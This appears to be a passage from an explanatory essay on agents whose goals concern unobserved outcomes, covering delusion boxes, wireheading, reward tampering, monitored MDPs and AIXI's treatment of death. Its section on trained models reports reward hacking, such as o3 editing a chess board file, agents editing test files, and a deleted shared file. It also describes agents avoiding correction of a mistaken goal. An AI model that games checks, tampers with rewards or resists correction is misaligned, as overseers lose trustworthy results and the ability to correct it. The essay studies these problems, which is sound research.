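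While the lamps are connected, the agent can always guess correctly, because r is whatever the s lamp showed one step earlier. If it disconnects them, it still knows r for one more step. After that it has to work out s from the rules, and the 1% exceptions accumulate. Its guesses are 99% reliable on the second and third steps, 98% on the fourth, and about 72% after seventy steps, and their reliability keeps falling toward 50%. The agent gains nothing in return, because it gets no utility from the lamps themselves. Hibbard therefore proves that this agent will not use its delusion box. In a second example, where the goal concerns a variable that the agent can observe, deluding itself would reduce its average utility from 0.875 to 0.5.

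Hibbard concludes from the examples that, in general, agents with model-based utility functions need accurate estimates of the world and so have to keep observing it. But two examples don't prove this for every such agent, and Hibbard admits an exception. An agent that has learned an accurate model of a deterministic world no longer needs to observe it. Without the 1% exceptions, the agent in the first example could calculate r correctly forever, whether or not the lamps were connected.

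The exception matters less than it may seem. In a deterministic world the agent no longer has a reason to keep the lamps connected, but it has no reason to disconnect them either, and it would leave the switch alone if using it had any downside. Likewise, Alice has no use for accurate news after her only gift, but she still has no reason to pay for a false report. Hibbard's proof relies on a further reason for refusing false evidence, which is that it leads to worse choices later. The variable r is also less remote than the child's fate, because the v lamp shows r's value one step later.

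An agent could also cheat by rewriting its utility function. Hibbard proves that an agent won't do this if it judges possible changes to itself by its current utility function, whether or not that function is model-based. The proof assumes that nothing outside the agent can read or alter its program, and that the agent changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement.

### Learning a goal from a signal that can be corrupted

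Hibbard's method requires a designer to describe the goal in terms that will match something in the learned model. This is difficult if the goal is as vague as making people happy, or if the model is a neural network that nobody can interpret. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, wanted an agent that could learn its goal from rewards without a reason to corrupt them. Such corruption is usually called "wireheading", after experiments in which rats neglected to eat so they could keep stimulating their brains through an electrode.

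In the model, a person with utility function u* looks at the state s of the world and gives the reward u*(s). The agent receives d(u*(s)), where d changes nothing unless the agent has tampered with its sensor. The agent doesn't know u*, but it has credences about which function u* is and updates them when it receives a reward.

Learning about u* doesn't by itself stop the agent from cheating. Suppose a chess machine can steer the game to a neutral position or to a lost one. It has a credence of 2/3 in the correct utility function, which assigns −1 to a loss, and 1/3 in an incorrect one, which assigns 1 to a loss. Both assign 0 to the neutral position. By the machine's present credences, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it should prefer the neutral position. But if it loses on purpose and jams its sensor to always read 1, it will receive a reward of 1 for a loss, which is possible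 only under the incorrect function. It will then become certain that losing is good, and because it judges plans by its later credences, it gives this plan a value of 1. Everitt and Hutter prove that without some further restriction, a learner of this kind values every action exactly as a reward maximiser does.

They therefore permit an action only if the agent considers each possible reward exactly as likely as its credences about u* imply. The chess machine has a credence of only 1/3 that a loss deserves a reward of 1, but jamming the sensor makes that reward certain, so the rule forbids jamming. After a permitted action, seeing the reward can change the agent's credences about u*, but the agent can't expect them to shift in any particular direction. Each permitted action's value is then its expected utility under the agent's present credences, which is −1/3 for losing.

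Everitt and Hutter tested this in a small simulation with 20 states and four kinds of sensor behaviour. The reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor reported the maximum reward of 3. Under most settings, the rule left the restricted agent only states where the sensor worked properly.

The result assumes that the agent acts once and receives one reward, and that its predictions of rewards match its credences about u* when the sensor is intact. It also assumes that at least one action is permitted and that the sensor stays intact unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. The rule still allows some tampering. In the neutral position, where both functions give 0, the machine could jam its sensor at 0 and still satisfy the rule, though it would gain nothing by doing so.

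Everitt and Hutter also show that a state-based utility function isn't enough to prevent wireheading. The state of the world includes the agent's own sensors, so "the number on my sensor is high" is a goal about the state of the world, and jamming the sensor achieves it. They prove that an agent has no direct reason to tamper with its sensors if its utility function depends only on the rest of the world. Similarly, if Alice wanted the note from Letter for its own sake, that would be a goal about the world too, and buying the note would really satisfy it.

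### When an agent has a reason to tamper

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses both forged inputs and altered reward functions using diagrams whose arrows lead from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to tamper with something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. When such a path exists, the agent may have a reason to tamper, but the diagram alone can't show that it does.

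In a simulated grid, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The owner wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds until the agent passes the owner, who corrects the function. The agent can also change the rewards itself by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reward maximiser changes them so that both objects earn reward, then collects them all.

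Scoring the future with the present reward function stops the agent from changing the payments, but it can also make the agent resist correction when its goal is mistaken. If the agent foresees that it would pursue diamonds after a correction, it avoids the owner and goes on gathering rocks, because its present function rewards rocks. Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative agent that plans as if it will always keep its present function. This agent has no reason to avoid the owner, so it gets corrected and gathers diamonds, but only because it plans on a false assumption about its own future behaviour.

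Both agents need the reward function to affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the function, for example, the agent might alter it to persuade them that it would cooperate. The function must also score the state of the world and not its own settings. For the agent that foresees corrections, Everitt and colleagues also assume that the settings carry no information about how the world will change. Otherwise the agent might alter them just to learn something from the owner's reaction.

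In another version of the grid, the agent can make itself see diamonds that aren't there, which Everitt and colleagues compare to taping pictures to a camera lens. They find that Hibbard's remedy, calculating reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, works under three conditions. The agent must have no incentive to tamper with the model that produces its beliefs, and the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly. Observations must also sometimes reveal whether the task is going well, because a model trained only to predict observations doesn't need to represent anything that never affects them. This last condition is a serious obstacle for goals like Alice's, since a machine trained this way might have no variable for a child it will never receive information about.

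An agent whose goal depends on people's reactions can also corrupt those reactions. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Demski and Scott Garrabrant, raises the possibility that an agent that scores plans with its current utility function might drug people to make its job easier, without needing to tamper with its sensors or that function. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading, and calls a reward maximiser's incentive to seize its reward the easy problem.

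### Cheating by trained models

Language models sometimes pass a check without doing the task the check is supposed to measure. In a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, models had to win a game of chess against Stockfish, an engine they had no realistic chance of beating. Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that OpenAI's o3 won no games fairly but hacked the environment in 88% of its runs, in one case by editing the file that stored the board. The older o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of its 123 runs.

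Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, a term that covers several kinds of shortcut. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems that they could cheat on by storing the answers to the test cases or by editing the test files. Storing the answers takes advantage of a weak test. Editing the files is closer to what Everitt and colleagues mean by tampering, because it changes the test itself.

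Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with results for 20 models on ordinary tasks that offer a chance to cheat. Each rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives the lowest rate as 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and reports 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

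The cheating rates alone are not enough to conclude that Gemini 3.8 Flash wants a high score and GPT-6.2 Astra wants to do the task. One reason is that Gray Swan can count an action as cheating even when it accomplishes the task. In an example Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams, and it deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. This did free up space, so an agent that cared only about the task might have done the same.

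The chess experiment has a different limitation. Because o3 had almost no chance of winning honestly, we can't infer from its hacking whether it would have given up a real win for a false one. It might have been trying to get a good result recorded, or it might have interpreted "win" to include any way of ending the game in its favour.

Misunderstanding can't explain every case. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), models that exploited bugs in scoring code showed that they knew users didn't want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concludes that the models seem misaligned with users' goals. This is good evidence that those models weren't pursuing what their users wanted, but it doesn't show what they were pursuing. A model might choose an action because it predicts that action will get the highest score. Or it might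 take certain shortcuts out of habit, without considering the score, because training rewarded them so often. TechRadar quotes Gray Swan's explanation that training can teach a model to satisfy a check while skipping the work behind it, which is compatible with either possibility.

Cheating also depends on how people word the task. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs* found that small sets of scenarios gave very different results when the prompts varied. Mantas Mazeika, who helped create the CheatBench test, said in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control cheating. A model that cheats less after such an instruction may care about what the user wants, or it may have taken the instruction as a sign that somebody will check.

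A low rate is just as ambiguous. A model whose only goal was a high score would still work honestly whenever that was the easiest way to pass or it expected to be caught cheating. Mazeika says that models know people are monitoring them and that evading the monitors can be the most efficient way to get their reward. Rates also differ between tests. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on CheatBench, which IT Brew gives as 11%, but its rate on Gray Swan's test was 4.1%.

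A more informative experiment would separate the task from its score, much as Letter separates good news from the child's survival. Researchers could let a model choose between finishing a task but having it recorded as a failure, and leaving it unfinished but having it recorded as a success. Both options would have to be equally easy, and the model would have to understand that the user wanted the work done and would never see the record. If it chose the recorded success across many kinds of tasks, that would be much stronger evidence that its goal was the score. If it finished the work, a desire for the score could not explain its choice, although it might have wanted to please the user or suspected a test.

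## Learning when the outcome is never shown

Honest evidence can't help Alice if she never receives any. Suppose she gives every year, each time for a different child, and the child's true chance of living stays at 0.4 with Nets and 0.6 with Clinic. Her credence of 0.7 in nets counts as much as ten past cases in which seven children lived. If she received an accurate report each year, about eight of the first twenty children would live, and her credence in nets would fall to (7 + 8)/(10 + 20) = 0.5, the same as her credence in the clinic. She would switch soon afterwards. Without reports she pays for nets forever, and on average one more child dies every five years than if she had paid for the clinic.

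Alice wants the same thing in both versions, but she can learn how to get it only in the version with reports. There, what happens in the village can influence her choice the following year, so the first step of the sceptical argument is easier to question over a series of choices.

An agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) makes this point about agents whose goals concern the state of their surroundings, but who see only observations. In one example, an agent must take one action in one state and a different action in the next, though the two states look identical. An agent without memory that always responds to the same observation in the same way can't do this, but one that counts its steps could, even though it would never see any difference between the states.

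### Two medicines and no news

*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) starts with a donor much like Alice, who lives in Dominica, gives to the Against Malaria Foundation and usually never sees the result. Kosoy then constructs a very simple problem that no agent can learn to solve. We can picture it as a donor who ships one of two unlabelled medicines, A or B, to a patient on an island every day. One makes the patient well and the other makes the patient ill. The patient's health depends only on the latest shipment, so no mistake is permanent. The donor never receives any information from the island.

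| Hypothesis | Reward after sending A | Reward after sending B |
|---|---|---|
| A is the good medicine | 1 | 0 |
| B is the good medicine | 0 | 1 |

The donor observes the same thing under both hypotheses, whatever they send, so they can't learn which is true however many shipments they make. But they should always send A if A is the good medicine, and always send B if B is.

To measure what the donor loses, let each day's reward count γ times as much as the previous day's, where γ is a number below 1. The reward on the first day, before any shipment arrives, is 1/2. A donor who considers the hypotheses equally likely expects 1/2 on every later day too, so every policy has the expected total

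1/2 + γ/2 + γ²/2 + … = 1/2 × 1/(1 − γ)

Someone who knew which medicine was good from the start would get 1 on every day after the first, for a total of

1/2 + γ + γ² + … = 1/2 + γ/(1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9, these totals are 5 and 9.5, so the donor's regret is 4.5.

We can replace each day's hidden reward with the donor's expectation of it, which is the same averaging that turned Alice's u into u′. This leaves the expected total of every policy unchanged, but it changes the regret.

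| Total for γ = 0.9 | With the hidden reward | With its expectation instead |
|---|---|---|
| Donor who doesn't know which medicine is good | 5 | 5 |
| Donor who knows from the start | 9.5 | 5 |
| Regret | 4.5 | 0 |

The replacement reward is 1/2 every day, whichever medicine the donor sends. The better-informed donor knows which one works, but Kosoy explains that the replacement reward is still calculated as if nobody knew, so that donor gets no more reward than the uninformed one. By this measure, the uninformed donor does as well as anyone could, even if the patient is ill every day.

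This matters because learning theorists call a problem learnable when an agent's average regret per day shrinks towards zero as it plans over longer periods. On the island, average regret approaches 1/2. With the replacement reward it is always zero, which would make an unlearnable problem look learnable. So even though u and u′ lead to the same choices, a theory of learning has to use the hidden reward.

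The donor's goal is still coherent. A donor who thinks A is 60% likely to be the good medicine should send A every day, for an expected reward of 0.6. Kosoy accepts that an agent could maximise expected utility under its prior in this way, but points out that this gives no guarantee of how well it will do in any particular environment.

### Rewards that an experiment could measure

On the island, the reward depends on whether the patient is healthy or sick, but the donor could not observe any difference between the two. Kosoy compares this to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence and condition have no effect on how the world behaves. Kosoy proposes attaching rewards to "instrumental states" instead of hidden ones. An instrumental state fully specifies how likely the agent would be to observe each thing under every course of action open to it. Two situations that give the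 same probabilities whatever the agent does are the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward.

The reward must also treat mixtures consistently. Suppose an agent can test a sealed box only once, by shaking it or weighing it, because either test destroys the box. The instrumental state then consists of p, the probability that the box rattles if shaken, and q, the probability that it is heavy if weighed. One permitted reward is (p + q)/2. The agent can estimate it by tossing a coin to choose the test, then scoring 1 for a rattle or a heavy reading and 0 otherwise. The average score is p/2 + q/2, which equals the reward, so each score is an unbiased, though noisy, estimate of it.

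Suppose the agent wants boxes that both rattle and are heavy. In the first batch, half the boxes do both and the other half do neither. In the second, half only rattle and half are only heavy. A box drawn at random from either batch has p = q = 1/2, so no test can tell the batches apart. But the agent wants half the boxes in the first batch and none in the second. Kosoy's condition excludes this goal, although it would allow a goal about rattling alone or heaviness alone.

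Kosoy proves that every permitted reward has an experiment, like the coin toss, that is certain to end and whose average score equals the reward of the state in which it began. Conversely, any experiment of this kind with bounded scores defines a permitted reward. The proof assumes that observations in the far future matter less and less to the reward. A single score can be far from the reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, the proof uses scores between −2 and 2, so one run might give a value that the reward could never have.

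Observing an outcome can also ruin it. Kosoy imagines Clippy, a machine that wants paperclips, using levers outside a box to control mechanical arms inside. The arms can bend scrap metal into paperclips, while mice run around in the box causing damage. Clippy hears sounds that hint at what is happening. It can also open a shutter and look in, but this makes the arms thrash and wreck whatever they have made. Clippy should therefore open the shutter only occasionally, to learn which lever movements work. Most of its paperclips will exist only while it can't see them. A machine that wanted to *see* paperclips would keep opening the shutter, since unseen paperclips would have no value to it.

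A reward can be hidden even when everything else is visible. In another of Kosoy's examples, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold, but it doesn't know whether gold or silver is heavier until it runs an experiment. For problems of this kind, where the agent sees the state but must learn its reward, Kosoy proves that average regret does shrink to zero, as long as no mistake is irreversible and the experiments don't take too long on average. The bound on regret shrinks more slowly than when rewards are visible, probably because the agent in the proof keeps stopping its work to run experiments. Ignoring logarithmic factors, cutting the bound to a tenth requires a planning period 1,000 times as long, rather than 100 times.

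The remedy rules out any goal about a fact that leaves no observable trace. An agent couldn't want there to have been no chocolate cake at the centre of the Sun in 2003, or want a colony to flourish after the colony had passed beyond the reach of any signal. Kosoy's comparison with the Flying Spaghetti Monster suggests that we lose little by giving up such goals, but the colony is much harder to dismiss because people would live there.

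Whether a goal meets Kosoy's condition also depends on what the agent can do. Kosoy counts the well-being of people in Africa as measurable, and it is for anyone who can go and look. But if Alice can only ever choose among her three gifts, "the child lives" and "the child dies" are the same instrumental state for her, so her goal doesn't meet the condition. Her goal would meet it if she could fly there, but it would be strange if being able to travel determined whether she could care about the child. Kosoy's condition makes sense for proving that a learner will succeed, but it is too strict as an account of what an agent can want.

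Kosoy also considers a looser condition, which lets the reward depend on the agent's history as well as on the instrumental state. This allows more goals, but it is too permissive, because for any behaviour one can construct a reward of this kind that makes that behaviour optimal.

### Processes that hide the reward

Another approach keeps the hidden reward and models whatever hides it. Researchers usually model reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the current state, acts and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) adds a monitor, which determines whether the agent sees its reward. The monitor has its own states, such as a camera being on or off, and its own penalties. The environment generates a reward after every action,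 and the agent's task is to maximise the total, including the rewards it doesn't see.

One example is a household robot that learns from its owner's reactions. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, nobody reacts, and the floor may dry before the owner gets home, but the spill is still bad. Since the owner's presence affects only whether the robot sees a reaction, the robot can learn while it is watched that spilling water is bad and apply this when it is alone.

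Parisi and colleagues show how an agent can go wrong when it doesn't see some of its rewards. Their agents cross a grid of nine squares to reach a goal worth 1. In one version, some squares carry a penalty of 10, and the agent can give up 0.2 of reward on any step to see that step's reward. An agent that treats unseen rewards as zero walks over the penalty squares without looking, then looks when it reaches the goal. An agent that ignores every step on which it saw no reward ends up looking all the time. An agent does better if it records the average reward it has seen for each action in each state and uses that average when it can't see the reward.

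Parisi and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the best policy if it can get from any situation to any other, it can see every reward at least some of the time, and the monitor never reports a false reward, though it may withhold one. Because of the last condition, the proof doesn't cover delusion boxes or Alice's Letter.

If some rewards are never visible, the agent may be unable to tell several possible environments apart. The problem is solvable if a single policy is best in all of them, and unsolvable otherwise. Researchers call it hopeless if the agent can't rule out any policy as the best one, as when it never sees any rewards. The island example is hopeless, and so is Alice's choice if we treat the child's survival as a hidden reward and she has no other source of information.

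### Assuming the worst

*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for unsolvable cases. The agent can't distinguish the real environment from others that have the same states, actions, transitions and monitor, and differ only in the rewards it can never see. Under the rule, the agent assumes that each of these rewards has the lowest possible value and follows the policy that would be best in that case.

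In the paper's example of the rule, an agent can go left, up or right. Right leads to a snake and up leads to gold bars. Left leads either to another snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see the result of going left. After trying left often enough to conclude that it will never see the result, the agent assumes there is a snake and takes the gold, even if the treasure is there.

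The difficulty is knowing when to stop looking. An agent that is optimistic about unseen rewards will keep returning to them forever, while a pessimistic one may avoid places where it would have seen a reward after a few more visits. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore have the agent alternate between two kinds of episode. In some it tries to see rewards that it has never seen, and in the others it assumes the worst about them and tries to do well. If it has tried an action n times without seeing the reward, it takes the chance of seeing it to be at most

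1 − e^(−β/n)

where a larger β makes the agent more persistent. With β = 3, this limit is 0.63 after three attempts, 0.10 after thirty and 0.01 after three hundred, so the agent gradually loses interest.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove that, with high probability, this method comes within any distance ε of the best worst-case policy on all but a limited number of steps. Their bound on that number is proportional to 1/(ε³ρ), where ρ is the smallest chance of seeing a reward, among the rewards the agent can see at all. If the monitor works 5% of the time instead of always, the bound is twenty times as large. They also show that, in a simpler setting, no method can improve much on this dependence on ρ.

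On 48 benchmark problems, the method beat the previous best algorithm on 43 and performed about as well on the other five. A separate test used a grid with a treasure chest worth 1, gold bars worth 0.1, a snake worth −10, and some squares whose rewards the agent could never observe. The new method learned to avoid those squares and reach the chest, even when the monitor worked only 5% of the time. The older algorithm kept moving onto them because it started with random guesses about their rewards and never got the data to correct them.

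This test shows that the method learns the intended policy, but not that pessimism is wise, because the unseen squares did carry the worst possible reward, −10. The method would have avoided them even if they had been worth 1 each.

### Worst case or prior

Suppose the snake has a value of −10, the gold 0.1 and the treasure 1, and the agent has a credence of 0.95 that going left leads to the treasure rather than the snake. The expected utility of going left is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45, so an agent that uses its prior to maximise expected utility goes left. An agent that follows the worst-case rule values going left at −10, so it takes the gold. The first agent would also take the gold if its credence in the treasure were below about 0.92.

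The stakes are higher if the agent faces this choice a hundred times. Going left leads to the same thing every time, and the agent never finds out what. Always going left brings a total of 100 if the treasure is there and −1,000 if the snake is, while always taking the gold brings 10. An agent whose bad prior sends it left would meet the snake a hundred times, whereas it would stop after the first encounter if it could see the results.

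An agent that uses its prior needs a credence it has good reason to trust, although nothing it sees later can correct that credence. An agent that follows the worst-case rule doesn't need a credence, but it must know the lowest possible reward. It also treats a one-in-a-million snake exactly like a probable one. That could be reasonable for a robot whose designers have no idea what lies to the left and can't tolerate a disaster, but it would be a poor rule for someone with good evidence about what is there.

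The rule can go badly wrong, as it does for Alice. She never sees whether any child lives, so her observations leave open an average hidden reward anywhere from 0 to 1 for each gift. The worst case is 0 for all three, so the rule can't rank Nets above Letter. If reading the note would give her even 0.01 of visible reward, following the rule means buying Letter, even though her own credences give Nets 0.7 and Letter 0.21. Alice still wants the child to live, but because she assumes the worst about everything hidden, she chooses as if she cared only about what she will see.

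### Learning from cases that somebody does see

The worst-case rule doesn't help Alice because it treats every unseen reward as unrelated to the rewards an agent has seen. But real donors know what nets have done in villages where somebody counted the survivors, and they expect other villages to be similar.

In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) gave this ability to a simulated robot that waters plants in a room. The robot earned 1 for watering a dry plant, and lost 1 for watering a wet one and 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. It saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. By the definitions above, the problem is unsolvable, because nothing the robot saw could rule out that watering plants was bad in the right half. But the robot used a neural network to predict rewards from what each situation looked like, and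 it learned to water plants properly in both halves. The network's average squared error was almost the same in each half.

Mohammedalamen and Bowling then added cacti to the right half, where watering one gives a reward of −1. The robot had never seen a reward involving a cactus, and it watered the cacti about as often as the plants. It succeeded in the original room because the unseen half followed the same rules as the half it had seen. In either room, the robot could not have learned from the rewards it observed whether the two halves followed the same rules.

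To make the robot more careful, the experiment used 500 networks trained from different random starting points. Their outputs tend to be similar for familiar things and to differ for unfamiliar ones. The robot repeatedly draws N networks at random and improves its policy according to the average of the k most pessimistic outputs. If k equals N, this is the ordinary average over the networks, much like using a prior. If k is 1 and N is large, this is close to assuming the worst.

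The snake-or-treasure choice shows what the numbers do. Suppose 95% of the networks predict treasure on the left and the rest predict a snake.

| Rule | Value of going left | Share predicting treasure needed to go left |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten networks | 0.45 | Above 92% |
| Average of the worst five of ten | −0.10 | Above 96% |
| Worst one of ten | −3.41 | Above 99% |
| Worst case | −10 | Never, unless all agree |

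Unlike the strict worst-case rule, the intermediate rules still respond to evidence, and would choose left if nearly all the networks predicted treasure. In the plant experiment, the robot saw rewards for both plants and cacti on the left, and met several new kinds of plant on the right. With a single network, it watered one of the new kinds about four times per episode, though this estimate is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 8.0). Both the five-of-ten and one-of-ten rules cut this to about a fifth, while the robot watered ordinary plants on the unseen side slightly more than before. These results suggest that a robot can be wary of unfamiliar things without neglecting everything it can't check.

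However, the networks' disagreement is only a rough guide to danger, because the networks all learned from the same half of the room and could all make the same mistake. Donors face the same risk. If every study of nets took place where mosquitoes bite at night, the studies could agree closely and still mislead Alice about a village where mosquitoes bite during the day.

Where inspections are possible, a donor can reduce this risk by paying to inspect a random sample of villages. Sampling 5% would make learning slow, but every kind of village would have some chance of a visit. Inspecting only the villages near an airport might produce as many reports, but the donor would be in the same position as the robot that saw rewards in only half the room.

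## Outcomes after the agent has stopped

Alice never hears what became of the child, but she is still alive, so news from the village could in principle reach her. An agent that no longer exists cannot learn anything. Kosoy gives the example of a bodyguard robot whose main goal is to keep a certain person alive. Assassins open fire, and the robot can stop the bullets only with its own body. Doing so will destroy the robot, but it may give the person time to escape or somebody else time to stop the assassins. Blocking the bullets can therefore be the robot's best action, even though it will never learn whether the person survived.

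The outcome procedure needs no special rule for this case. The robot applies its present utility function to each predicted future, and a future in which the person lives can score well even if the robot isn't in it. The estimate procedure scores an action by what the robot's later self will estimate, so it has no estimate to use when there will be no later self. A designer has to supply a number instead, and that number will determine when the robot sacrifices itself.

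### One value for every ending

Kosoy's experiment-based rewards have the same problem, because they must be equal in any two situations that the agent could not tell apart by any course of action. In the theory, the agent acts and observes forever, so the simplest way to include death is to add a blank observation that the agent never receives while it exists and always receives afterwards. Once the robot is gone, it gets the same blank whether the person escaped or died. All these futures therefore count as a single instrumental state and have the same reward.

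Suppose the person's survival is worth 1 and the robot's future work is worth 0.3. If the robot stays out of the way, the person has a 0.2 chance of living, for a total value of 0.5. If it blocks the bullets, the chance is 0.9 when the person is next to a door and 0.3 in the middle of a room. The robot should block the bullets only near a door. But if its own destruction has a fixed value c, it compares c with 0.5 in both places, so it will block the bullets in both if c is above 0.5 and in neither if c is below 0.5.

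As a possible fix, Kosoy considers an agent that expects to become a "ghost", which still observes the real world but can no longer affect it. A preference for simple hypotheses might produce this expectation. If an AI system watches a room through a camera, a simple prediction is that the video will keep showing the same room after the system shuts down. The robot could then distinguish the person's escape from the person's death, because its ghost would see different things. Kosoy calls the construct very fragile and doubts that it would guarantee reasonable behaviour. The robot's sacrifice would depend on a false prediction about what it would see, and if it learned the truth it would lose its reason to save anyone.

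Another repair is to return to hidden rewards. The model can then contain many "dead" states that all produce the blank observation but have different rewards, depending on what happened to the person. This describes the robot's goal correctly, but the robot is no longer guaranteed to learn to do well, because Kosoy's proof about regret assumes that no mistake is irreversible and death is usually irreversible. The robot could still maximise expected utility under its prior, but Kosoy thinks this would take too much computation.

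Kosoy also suggests giving the agent an outside advisor who knows about some of the fatal mistakes. Rewards after death could then be anything, but rewards during life would still have to be measurable by safe experiments. Kosoy thinks it should be possible to prove that such an agent learns, but leaves the proof for later work. The agent's judgement about when to die would be only as good as its advisor's beliefs.

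Kosoy speculates that people who die for others may be doing something similar, with society as the advisor. On this account, self-sacrifice can make sense for individuals but not for humanity as a whole, which Kosoy finds intuitive. The account seems too narrow for many ordinary cases. A parent who pushes a child out of the path of a car may have learned from other people that cars are dangerous, but doesn't need their advice on whether the child's life matters.

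### AIXI's missing probability

AIXI, an idealised learner, predicts its observations with a mixture of programs that gives more weight to shorter ones. Some of these programs print a few observations and then run forever without printing another. No algorithm can identify all of them, so AIXI has to keep them in the mixture, and its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. For example, if the only possible observations are a green light and a red light, AIXI might assign 0.6 to green and 0.3 to red, leaving 0.1 unassigned.

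Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing 0.1 as AIXI's credence that it is about to die. After a history h and an action a, this credence is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ ν(o | h, a), summed over all observations o

An agent that receives no more observations can take no more actions, because its policy chooses actions in response to observations. Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximises total reward, dying in this sense is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is 0 forever.

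That zero appears because the missing outcomes add nothing to the sum, not because anyone chose it as a judgement about the world after AIXI's death. Subtracting 1 from every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, but here it can. If AIXI can either earn 0.6 at every step or choose certain death, it stays alive. After the subtraction, it would earn −0.4 at every step by staying alive, while death would still count as 0, so it chooses death. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this to build an agent that destroys itself once it becomes capable enough, though they concede that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too.

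AIXI also has trouble learning how likely it is to die. Suppose it gives equal credence to two environments that look the same, except that one has a 50% chance of killing it at each step. If it survives three steps, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the safe environment, and after ten steps they are about 1,000 to 1. This happens even if AIXI is in the dangerous environment, because only its own death could count against the safe one, and it can't learn from that. A bodyguard that reasoned this way might walk into gunfire because it had survived so often, and an observer could mistake its confidence for self-sacrifice. If AIXI has never jumped off a cliff, it can still believe that jumping would kill it.

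### Death or ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI from rewards to utility functions over histories, so they must decide how to treat histories that stop. On the death reading, a finite history is an agent's whole life and needs its own utility. On the ignorance reading, a program has only stopped making predictions, and the missing probability belongs to continuations about which AIXI knows nothing. Wyeth and Hutter consider every way of distributing that probability among the continuations and value a policy by the worst case.

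In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a short note on this work, Wyeth writes that nobody has sufficiently justified the death reading. An informal essay, *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, gives the reasons. Programs tend to stop producing output after histories that are easy to describe, many of which are unrelated to the agent's destruction. AIXI could also expect its body to be destroyed but its observations to continue. It might predict blackness, or a view of events it could no longer influence, like Kosoy's ghost. Wyeth pictures the time after his own death in both ways when he makes plans whose results he won't live to see.

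The two readings can recommend different actions. In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, an agent chooses between two actions at every step. We can picture a machine that runs at normal speed for a reward of 1 or at double speed for a reward of 2. At double speed, it has a 1/2 chance of burning out before the reward arrives. Rewards count for less the later they come, with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A machine that always runs at normal speed gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. On the death reading, a machine that always runs at double speed gets

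2 × 1/2 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/8 × 1/8 + … = 2/3

Each term is the reward of 2 multiplied by its weight and by the chance that the machine is still running. Normal speed is better.

On the ignorance reading, the machine may not have burned out when the predictions stop. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every later step. The machine therefore gets at least 1 at each step, plus an extra 1 while the predictions continue, for a total of 1 + 1/3 = 4/3. Wyeth and Hutter note only that this value exceeds 2/3, but it also exceeds 1, so double speed is now better. If a reward of 0 were possible, the worst continuation would give no reward and both readings would give a total of 2/3.

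Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason to assume the worst. The missing probability could instead go to the programs that are still making predictions. The machine would then expect to collect 2 forever at double speed, for a total of 2.

These totals exclude everything that happens after the machine burns out. Suppose the owner will then sell its parts and give the money to a hospital, and let b be the value of that gift on the same scale as the rewards. A machine that always runs at double speed is certain to burn out eventually, since its chance of lasting n steps is 1/2ⁿ. With the gift included, its total on the death reading is 2/3 + b.

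| How we treat the missing probability | Always normal speed | Always double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst | 1 | 4/3 |
| Ignorance, relying on the remaining predictions | 1 | 2 |
| Death, with a benefit b afterwards | 1 | 2/3 + b |

Double speed is therefore better than normal speed if b is more than 1/3. This compares only two fixed policies. A machine that could mix them would always gain by postponing its first risky step, so it would have no best policy.

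The worst-case version of the ignorance reading does not use b. It gives a history that stops the value of its worst possible continuation, so stopping can never be better than going on from the same point. An agent using this rule might risk its existence for rewards it hoped to collect first, but it could never count its end as a gain, whatever the hospital received.

### Concern for the hospital or a price on stopping

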